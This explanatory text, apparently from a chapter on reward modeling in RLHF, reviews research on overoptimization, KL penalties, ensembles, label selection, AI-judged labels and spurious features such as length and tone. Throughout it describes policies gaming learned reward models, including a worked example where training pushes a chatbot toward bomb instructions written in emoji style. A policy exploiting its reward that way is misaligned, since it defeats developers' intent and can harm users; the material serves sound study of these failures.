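Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that when rewards add up over steps, replacing $H$ step rewards with one reward at the end multiplies the error by $H$ in the worst case. The error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so reaching the same accuracy takes $H^2$ times as many responses. With ten steps, that means 100 times as many responses and ten times as many labels, since each response has one label instead of ten. With comparisons, the error depends on length in the same way, apart from constants that depend on the choice model.

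The number of responses needed can be much higher when steps combine in other ways. For example, a lock might have 20 switches and open only if all of them are in the right position. Someone who tries random settings and learns only whether the lock opened needs about a million attempts on average. With feedback on each switch, one attempt is enough. Ren and Xie prove that when every step must succeed, any method that learns from a fixed dataset may need on the order of $2^H$ responses, even if the data cover each individual step well.

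Pretraining usually keeps language models out of this situation. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, independently, solves the whole problem 12% of the time, which gives outcome training plenty of successes to learn from. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Outcome rewards can therefore work well for improving a skill the model already partly has, but fail for one it almost entirely lacks.

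Collecting new data during training doesn't always help. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that in this setting, too, late rewards usually increase the data needed by only a modest factor, but they construct a two-step problem where the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features. They also show that fitting a reward model separately, before deciding what to explore, can keep an algorithm from ever collecting the data that would correct the model.

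In these hard cases, enough labels would still eventually identify the best policy. But more late labels don't help when the developer cares about something that doesn't affect the labels. If a program checks only the final answer, a valid proof and a lucky guess get the same reward, so no number of checks will train the policy to produce proofs rather than guesses. Annotators who compare complete responses can see the reasoning and penalize a bad step, but only if they notice it.

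## Few comparisons and strong optimization

Even if a single judge labels every comparison without error, a reward model trained on too few of these labels can still make the policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in models from the GPT-3 era in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later work still builds on their curves.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT to label comparisons, because measuring the same effect with people would have taken far more labels than the researchers could afford. They treated the model's score, the *gold* score, as the true reward, so the response with the higher gold score won every comparison. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held out 10% for testing, and trained *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

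They then optimized against each proxy using *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They also used reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods, the average gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose among 10 responses, it picked "A sponge". Among 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it picked a wrong answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is a flawed substitute for a person, and the experiment only measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model.

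### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, it has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fit the average gold score, counted from the starting policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

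The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

For example, let $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for one reward model, and $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.3$ for a weaker one. These are round numbers for illustration, not fitted values. The last two columns show the gain in gold score, in standard deviations.

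| Responses to choose from | KL | Stronger reward model | Weaker reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | −0.47 |

The stronger model does best when choosing among about 147 responses, and the weaker one when choosing among about 15. With 60,000 responses, the weaker model's choice is worse on average than a random response from the starting policy.

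The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently because a logarithm grows slowly. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, it peaks at a KL of 7.4 and returns to zero only at about 55. But reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

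### How labels and model size move the peak

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. At 2,000, the test loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. More training on the same comparisons couldn't make up for the missing information. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and clearly improved the gold score.

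Above the threshold of 2,000 comparisons, adding more raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ didn't follow a simple pattern. This threshold comes from a setup with noise-free labels and GPT-3 models, so it isn't a general minimum.

Larger proxies also did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same across sizes while $\beta$ fell. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height by about a third. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

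Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. A response that the proxy scores $s$ points above average is then better by

$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

on average. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Stronger optimization would waste half its effort, but it would never make responses worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data, where a high proxy score no longer indicates a high gold score. In other words, the problem is coverage.

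### Replications up to 2026

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, newer proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They also derived a limit on how much any method can gain:

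$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses. The theory treats responses as a common pool, and $p$ is the chance that one of them suits a given prompt.

The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and both terms come from this fact. Picking the best of $N$ responses produces a KL of about $\log N$, which gives the first term. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. In this theory, the labels contain no information about any other response.

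A KL budget much larger than $\log(pM)$ therefore has no benefit and risks overoptimization. With 100,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the second term is about 7.6, and doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit on the gain by about 38%.

The experiments show diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

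Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The gains may come largely from adding prompts, and the result may not hold for datasets with one comparison per prompt. They also used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer can't do. Finally, they selected or reweighted the starting policy's responses without training a policy.

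### A low average error and a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when training a reward model to a very small error on new comparisons is enough to avoid overoptimization. It calls a data distribution *safe* if every reward model with a small enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. Regret is how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's, as a fraction of the range between the worst policy and the best.

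If the data include every possible response with some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but the required error is tiny. For single responses, it is roughly the probability of the rarest prompt-response pair in the data times the regret the developer will accept. If that probability is one in a million and the acceptable regret is 10%, the average error must stay below about a ten-millionth of the reward range.

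Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed error, many distributions are unsafe, including in RLHF with a KL penalty. In RLHF, a distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, the starting policy gives some bad response with sufficiently low probability. A reward model can then be almost perfect on average and still give that response a very high score.

One example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the instructions in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 100 such styles, at least one of them must make up 1% or less of any dataset. With an allowed error of 1%, a reward model could get that style completely wrong, so no dataset would be safe.

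To see how the policy gets worse, suppose there are only two possible responses to the bomb request. The starting policy refuses 99.9% of the time and gives instructions in emoji 0.1% of the time. The true rewards are 0 for the refusal and −10 for the instructions, but the reward model scores the instructions 1. If the comparisons come from the starting policy, only 0.2% include both responses, so the mistake adds just 0.003 to the average log-loss.

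Training with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of the instructions by about 22,000, as it does for any gap of 1 in reward-model score. The trained policy gives the instructions 96% of the time. Its average reward-model score rises from 0.001 to 0.96, but its average true reward falls from −0.01 to −9.6. Gans (2026) also finds, in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, that RLHF can amplify errors in the learned reward.

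In this example, a bad response with starting probability $p$ becomes more common than the refusal if the reward model scores it higher by more than about $\beta\log(1/p)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this threshold is about 0.7 for a response that starts at one in a thousand and 1.4 for one that starts at one in a million. The KL penalty therefore protects against rare bad responses as long as the reward model's errors are modest.

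The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't estimate how often training produces such a reward model. A network that has learned to penalize bomb instructions in plain English will probably penalize many other versions of those instructions. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the failures they describe could explain why jailbreaks are so hard to eliminate, but they call their results weak evidence about current methods.

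### KL penalties and extreme errors

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far from the initial policy, but the gold score at any given KL was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose this probability is $1/t^2$ under the starting policy, so one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by at least about 10. This costs a KL of only

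$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}}+0.99\,\log 0.99\;\approx\;0.08$$

The other 99% of responses are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. With rarer and more extreme errors, the policy can get the same gain at an even lower KL. If the probability of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, getting this gain the same way would require a KL of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary language-model text were close to normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense found strings so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

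This is reassuring about extreme scores in those two models, but the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score fell even though nobody had found extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### Pessimism and ensembles

A KL penalty discourages all unusual responses, including those with plenty of labels. *Pessimism* instead penalizes uncertainty. Suppose the estimated reward $\hat r(y)$ of each response is within $b(y)$ of the true reward, and the policy picks the response $\hat y$ with the highest value of $\hat r(y)-b(y)$. If $y^*$ is the best response, then

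$$r^*(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat y)-b(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(y^*)-b(y^*)\;\ge\;r^*(y^*)-2b(y^*)$$

With pessimism, the loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the best response, so the data only have to cover that response well. Without pessimism, the loss also depends on the uncertainty about the response with the highest estimate, which may have hardly any labels. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that pessimism can succeed under a coverage condition where a policy trained on the ordinary fit fails.

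For example, suppose an ordinary answer has an estimated reward of 2, give or take 0.2, and a strange one has an estimated reward of 3, give or take 4. Ranking by the estimates alone favors the strange answer, even though its true reward could be −1. A pessimistic method ranks by the low end of each range, 1.8 and −1, and so picks the ordinary answer. If the strange answer's true reward is 7, the pessimistic method has rejected the better answer.

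Nobody knows $b(y)$ for a large network, so a common substitute is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes taking the lowest score from any member of such an ensemble, or subtracting a penalty based on the variance of the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early test of the idea. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), experiments have found that these cautious scoring methods can greatly reduce overoptimization, especially when the labels are noisy.

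Ensembles of reward models work only if their members make different mistakes. If each of five models independently overrates a tenth of strange responses, all five overrate only one in 100,000. If the models share their mistakes, the lowest of their scores is as misleading as the others.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models make both independent and shared mistakes. Training a policy against one reward model didn't necessarily raise the policy's score from another trained on the same data, so the labels had left part of the reward undetermined. Ensembles helped, particularly when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than only separate fine-tuning runs. But the policy could still exploit some errors that every member shared.

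### New comparisons and better-chosen pairs

Another remedy is to collect comparisons on the policy's own responses and refit the reward model during training. After the emoji policy's training, 8.3% of random pairs include both a refusal and the instructions, up from 0.2%, so a thousand new comparisons would contain about 83 such pairs instead of two.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, then

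$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}=k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $d=4$, the gold score rises by 1.2 with one round and by 2.6 with two. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, so two rounds need about twice as many labels. The formula also predicts that adding rounds improves the score without limit, so it must eventually break down, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test it with repeated training.

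Developers can also choose pairs that are likely to be informative. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items with known values. Their best method runs in rounds, like a chess tournament, and each round pairs items whose comparison is hard to predict. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it.

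That is a large saving, but the simulation gave each item its own score. A reward model also learns about one response from comparisons of other responses, so random pairs may be less wasteful in practice. The simulated annotators split evenly only on items of similar value, whereas real annotators may split evenly because they overlook a difference.

*Information gain* is a more careful way to choose pairs. Suppose two reward models fit the existing labels equally well. If both predict a 50–50 split on some pair, its label won't help choose between them. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the label provides about 0.71 bits of information about which model is right.

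Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found a way to calculate this for neural networks with less computation. They track uncertainty about a small number of combinations of the network's weights instead of training many separate models. In simulated control tasks, their method needed no more labels than other Bayesian methods and ran much faster. They didn't test it on language models. Selection is also limited to the candidate responses, so the emoji instructions can't be picked for labeling if nobody has sampled them.

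### Millions of comparisons, many labeled by AI

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. Their main eight-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The number of labels explains little of this. In an earlier 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the small starting set brought no improvement. A model trained on 1.8% of the checked version, about 290,000 comparisons, beat the previous best model.

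Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared ways of checking the labels. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, checks by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had notes on what to look for, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines, code execution and AI assistants. This supports the earlier suggestion that helping annotators notice differences can be more useful than collecting extra labels.

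AI judges are cheap enough to label millions of pairs, but their systematic errors don't average out. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, correct them with a smaller set of human labels. Their loss is

$$L=\underset{\text{all pairs}}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\ell(\text{AI label})\;+\underset{\text{human-labeled pairs}}{\mathrm{avg}}\big[\ell(\text{human label})-\ell(\text{AI label})\big]$$

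where $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair. As in doubly robust estimation, the second term corrects the errors of the first.

Suppose people prefer the more realistic of two images 60% of the time, but an AI judge prefers it only 30% of the time. The judge labels all 4,000 pairs, and people label a random 1,000 of them. Combining the 1,000 human labels with the AI labels for the other 3,000 pairs gives 37.5%. The corrected method starts from the judge's 30% and adds the 30-point difference between the human and AI labels on the 1,000 pairs that both labeled, which gives the correct 60%.

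AI labels remain less informative than human ones even after the bias is removed. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of at least about 1.5 points, barely lower than with the 1,000 human labels alone. If the judge had no overall bias and agreed with people on 90% of pairs, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points, about the same as with 1,800 human labels. If the judge chose at random, the corrected estimate would be noisier than one from the human labels alone.

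Pham and colleagues report that their method nearly matched the results of full human labeling with a quarter of the human labels. They tested it on image generators, so the reduction may differ for language models. The correction can make the AI labels only as accurate as the human labels, and it can't fix mistakes about responses that appear in neither set.

### Benchmark scores and the trained policy

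Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark of labeled responses. The best-known benchmark is RewardBench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising scores on it from about 80 to above 90 didn't consistently improve results on seven newer benchmarks.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The new scores correlated closely with how well a reward model worked in best-of-n sampling, but they predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably. If the reward model and the policy came from different model families, the trained policy could be much worse than the benchmark score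 suggested.

Part of the reason is probably that best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of only 1.8 from that policy. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, until it produces responses unlike any in the benchmark.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as judges, which had similar scores on three benchmarks. Each judge supplied the rewards for training a copy of the same eight-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

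*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. Training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best results, while the policy trained with a seven-billion-parameter one raised its score partly by writing longer answers. This fits what Gao and colleagues found in 2022 about the size of reward models, though theirs were less than a twentieth as large as the 72-billion-parameter one.

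Benchmarks may get better at predicting such failures. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores predict the quality of the resulting policy much better than other benchmarks' scores do, in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. But a fixed set of responses can't include the new ones a policy will produce during training. A more direct check is to have people compare responses from successive versions of the policy, and to stop training when they no longer prefer the newer version's. With 400 comparisons, a win rate of 55% is two standard errors above an even split.

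## What a reward model learned from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

In 2022 Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons for training chatbots to be helpful and harmless. Each entry contains a conversation and two replies, one the annotator chose and one they rejected, but not the reason for the choice. If the chosen reply is more accurate, longer and more cheerful, the reward model has to learn from other entries which of these qualities the annotator cared about, and sometimes those entries don't contain enough information to determine this.

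Take a dataset in which every pair consists of a long correct answer and a short wrong one. Annotators care only about correctness, which is worth 2 points, and they choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The reward model gives $a$ points for being correct and $b$ points for being long. The labels determine only the sum, $a+b=2$:

| Credit for correctness | Credit for length | Long correct answer beats short wrong one | Short correct answer beats long wrong one |
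|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The first row is the true reward. The reward class contains it, unlike in the hedging example, where the class was too small. But all three rows fit the dataset equally well, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not change that.

The way the network represents the two features determines which row training ends up near. If both weights start at zero and the features have the same scale, the weights grow together and end at 1 each. If length is three times as large in the network's internal numbers, its weight grows three times as fast and each unit of weight counts three times as much, so length accounts for 1.8 of the 2 points. Length is easier to detect than correctness, so a real network may well rely on it more.

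A few pairs that break the pattern would be enough here. With 50 comparisons between short correct answers and long wrong ones, the standard error of $a-b$ is about 0.44, small enough to easily distinguish the true value of 2 from 0. But the developer has to suspect length before collecting such pairs, and real replies differ in many ways.

### The SEAL audit

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined what two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant had learned to reward. The earlier model was trained on three datasets covering web-based answers, summaries and synthetic instructions. The later one was trained on those three and Anthropic's data, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's data added.

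GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in the dataset for 19 features. Two were the *target* features, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were *spoiler* features, such as eloquence and positive tone, which a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then ran a regression of the reward model's scores on these features:

$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,\tau(t)+\varepsilon$$

Here $\tau(t)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ is the same for both texts in a pair, so it absorbs the effect of the conversation they share. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which Revel and colleagues call the *feature imprint*, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

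The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. In a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.09 means that annotators prefer the harmless reply 89% of the time, and a gap of 0.81 means that they prefer the eloquent one 69% of the time. So the later model rewards harmlessness, as Anthropic intended, but it still rewards eloquence a fair amount.

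Like the reward model, the regression can't divide credit between features that always occur together, so Revel and colleagues dropped any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation. Also, if harmless replies tended to have some unlisted feature that the model rewards, the regression would credit part of that reward to harmlessness.

### What the 26% counts

The later model gave the rejected reply the higher score in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this *alignment resistance*. Their abstract links the figure to the part of the data where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the annotators, but their definition and results count all 160,800 pairs:

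| Which reward models agreed with the annotator | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48% | 86% |
| Only the later one | 26% | 74% |
| Only the earlier one | 8% | 47% |
| Neither | 18% | 34% |

The resistance figure is the sum of the last two rows. (The 26% in the second row is a coincidence.)

Noise in the labels could produce a figure like this, although the word "resistance" suggests that the model failed to learn something. Label noise could also explain the similar accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models.

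When neither reward model agreed with the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward models about two times out of three. Some of the annotators' labels in these cases are probably mistakes. But language models trained on similar text may also share a bias, and Revel and colleagues suspect that they share some idea of what helpful and harmless mean. The difference in instructions may matter too. Annotators judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, and which one they judged was the hidden context in the earlier experiment on this dataset. GPT-4 Turbo instead weighed the two by one fixed rule.

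These agreement rates must leave out ties, because GPT-4 Turbo rated the two replies as equal in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Revel and colleagues also read some of the pairs and often couldn't tell the replies apart. The reward model usually gave the two replies similar scores, so a small change could reverse their order. It was more likely to contradict the label when the rejected reply was eloquent or harmless, or when the chosen one was sexually explicit. In such cases the error may be in the label rather than in what the model learned.

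Still, the later model did better than chance on the ambiguous pairs. To reach 74% overall, it must have matched at least 64% of their labels, even if it matched every label in the other 27% of the data. It had trained on these labels, so it may have memorized some. It may also have found real differences in quality that yes-or-no labels for helpfulness and harmlessness don't capture, or learned which style annotators like, since style can decide a choice when the substance is equal. More pairs like these would average out random choices but also teach the model more about style.

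### Rewording the replies

To separate style from substance, Revel and colleagues had a small language model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs, or about 1,600, and checked that the meaning stayed similar. The later model's agreement with the original labels fell from 74% to 71%.

They then looked at pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness marks had not changed, to see which changes in style made the model switch from agreeing with the label to contradicting it. Only tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a switch were 1.13 times as high when the chosen reply became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected one became more positive. If the chance of a switch is 10% without a change in tone, it rises to about 11%. The effect is small, at least for the mild changes they tested, but a policy in training can change its tone much more.

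### Length

The best-studied feature of this kind is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured its influence with seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD uses prompts from Anthropic's dataset, but its labels are generated automatically by prompting a language model for a good and a bad reply.

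| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

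For the fourth row, the researchers grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, RLHF raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens and the average reward by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that gain occurred among responses of similar length.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest reward at a chosen length. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as the RLHF policies did. AI models judged these comparisons, and they may favor long answers. But when the researchers picked the longest of the starting model's eight answers to each WebGPT question, those answers won only 48% of the time, even though they were longer than the answers from the policy trained on length. Training toward a target length under a KL penalty apparently improved the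 answers in other ways too.

The labels in these datasets favor longer responses only slightly. On WebGPT, 44% of them favored the shorter response, so the labels contain plenty of information for telling length and quality apart, but the reward models didn't use it well. Singhal and colleagues found that the models learned little from most pairs, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, favored the longer response.

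Removing the imbalance from the data had mixed results. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard RLHF policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only to 0.62.

Newer reward models can have the same problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a standard two-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 comparisons. They tested it on pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The model ranked only 33.6% of these pairs correctly, and its scores correlated with response length at 0.488.

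The paper's own model builds the reward from many nonnegative factors and pushes most of their weights toward zero, which lowered the correlation between response length and reward to 0.123. An accurate model should tend to score the longer response lower on these pairs, so 0.123 is an improvement but probably still too high.

### Reasons attached to labels

If the labels don't show why annotators made a choice, a developer can ask them. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that should always handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colors and measured how often the reward model still preferred the clip with the larger cube, in percent:

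| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, standard model | 57 | 63 | 60 | 69 |
| Picking, with reasons | 73 | 82 | 82 | 91 |
| Placing, standard model | 67 | 76 | 82 | 77 |
| Placing, with reasons | 75 | 85 | 94 | 92 |

Using ten times as many comparisons raised the standard model's accuracy by 10 to 12 points. The model could learn something from them because size is the only rule that works for both tasks. But the model also received a description of the task, so it could instead learn to prefer red when picking and blue when placing. In the picking task, 200 comparisons with reasons were more useful than 2,000 without reasons.

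The reason in this experiment was always "the cube is larger". A language encoder turns it into a vector $\psi$, and the method splits the network's representation $\phi$ of each clip into a part that points in the direction of $\psi$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel$$

Training requires the first part to explain the choice and penalizes any difference between the two clips in the reward from the second part. In the example with correct and long answers, the reason "because it's correct" would reduce the credit for length to zero and leave both points for correctness.

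Not every label needs a reason, since accuracy on the picking task was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had one. The advantage of training with reasons varied a lot between setups. With four tasks instead of two, the advantage in picking shrank to 77% against the standard model's 71%, and the standard model did better at pulling. When the models were given camera images instead of a list of sizes, colors and positions, the advantage in picking with four tasks grew to 96% against 53%.

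A program supplied both the choices and the reasons, and the reasons were always right. But people may not know why they preferred a response. Someone impressed by a long answer might sincerely say that it was more accurate, and the method would then credit the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues also acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

### Separating causal from incidental features

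Other researchers have tried to remove incidental features without asking annotators for more information. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the network's representation of a response into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A second network predicts annotators' choices from the non-causal part, and training changes that part until the predictions fail. Training also limits how much information the causal part can hold and requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

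On Anthropic's data, this raised accuracy on held-out labels from 70.6% to 72.3%. The standard model had seven billion parameters, far more than the 435 million of the models in the SEAL audit, but it still contradicted over a quarter of the labels.

The improvement was much larger when Yang and colleagues planted a misleading feature. They added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen replies in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and their model's by 1.7. (They call this a test of sycophantic bias, although the prefix doesn't flatter anyone.)

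It isn't clear why the method does so well, because the prefix predicts the training labels. When only one of the two replies has it, that reply is chosen 94% of the time. The best-fitting reward therefore gives the prefix about $\log 16=2.8$ points. The second network can't identify the prefix as incidental either. It strips the non-causal part of features that predict choices, which if anything should push the prefix into the causal part.

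Limiting the information in the causal part may matter more than the second network. InfoRM, an earlier method that uses such a limit but has no second network, lost only 4.0 points in the same test. But neither method gives the model information about what annotators care about. The labels would look the same if a real sign of quality appeared in the training data as often as the prefix that Yang and colleagues added.

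The new reward model also worked better for training. Qwen3-Max, another language model, compared replies to Anthropic's test prompts from two policies, one trained on the new reward model and one on the standard model. It preferred the first policy's replies 55% of the time and the second's 12%, with ties on the rest. In mathematics, the new model's scores hardly varied with length, while the standard reward models tended to penalize longer solutions. So a length bias can also favor short responses, in which case a fixed penalty on length could make it worse.

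### Writing out the differences first

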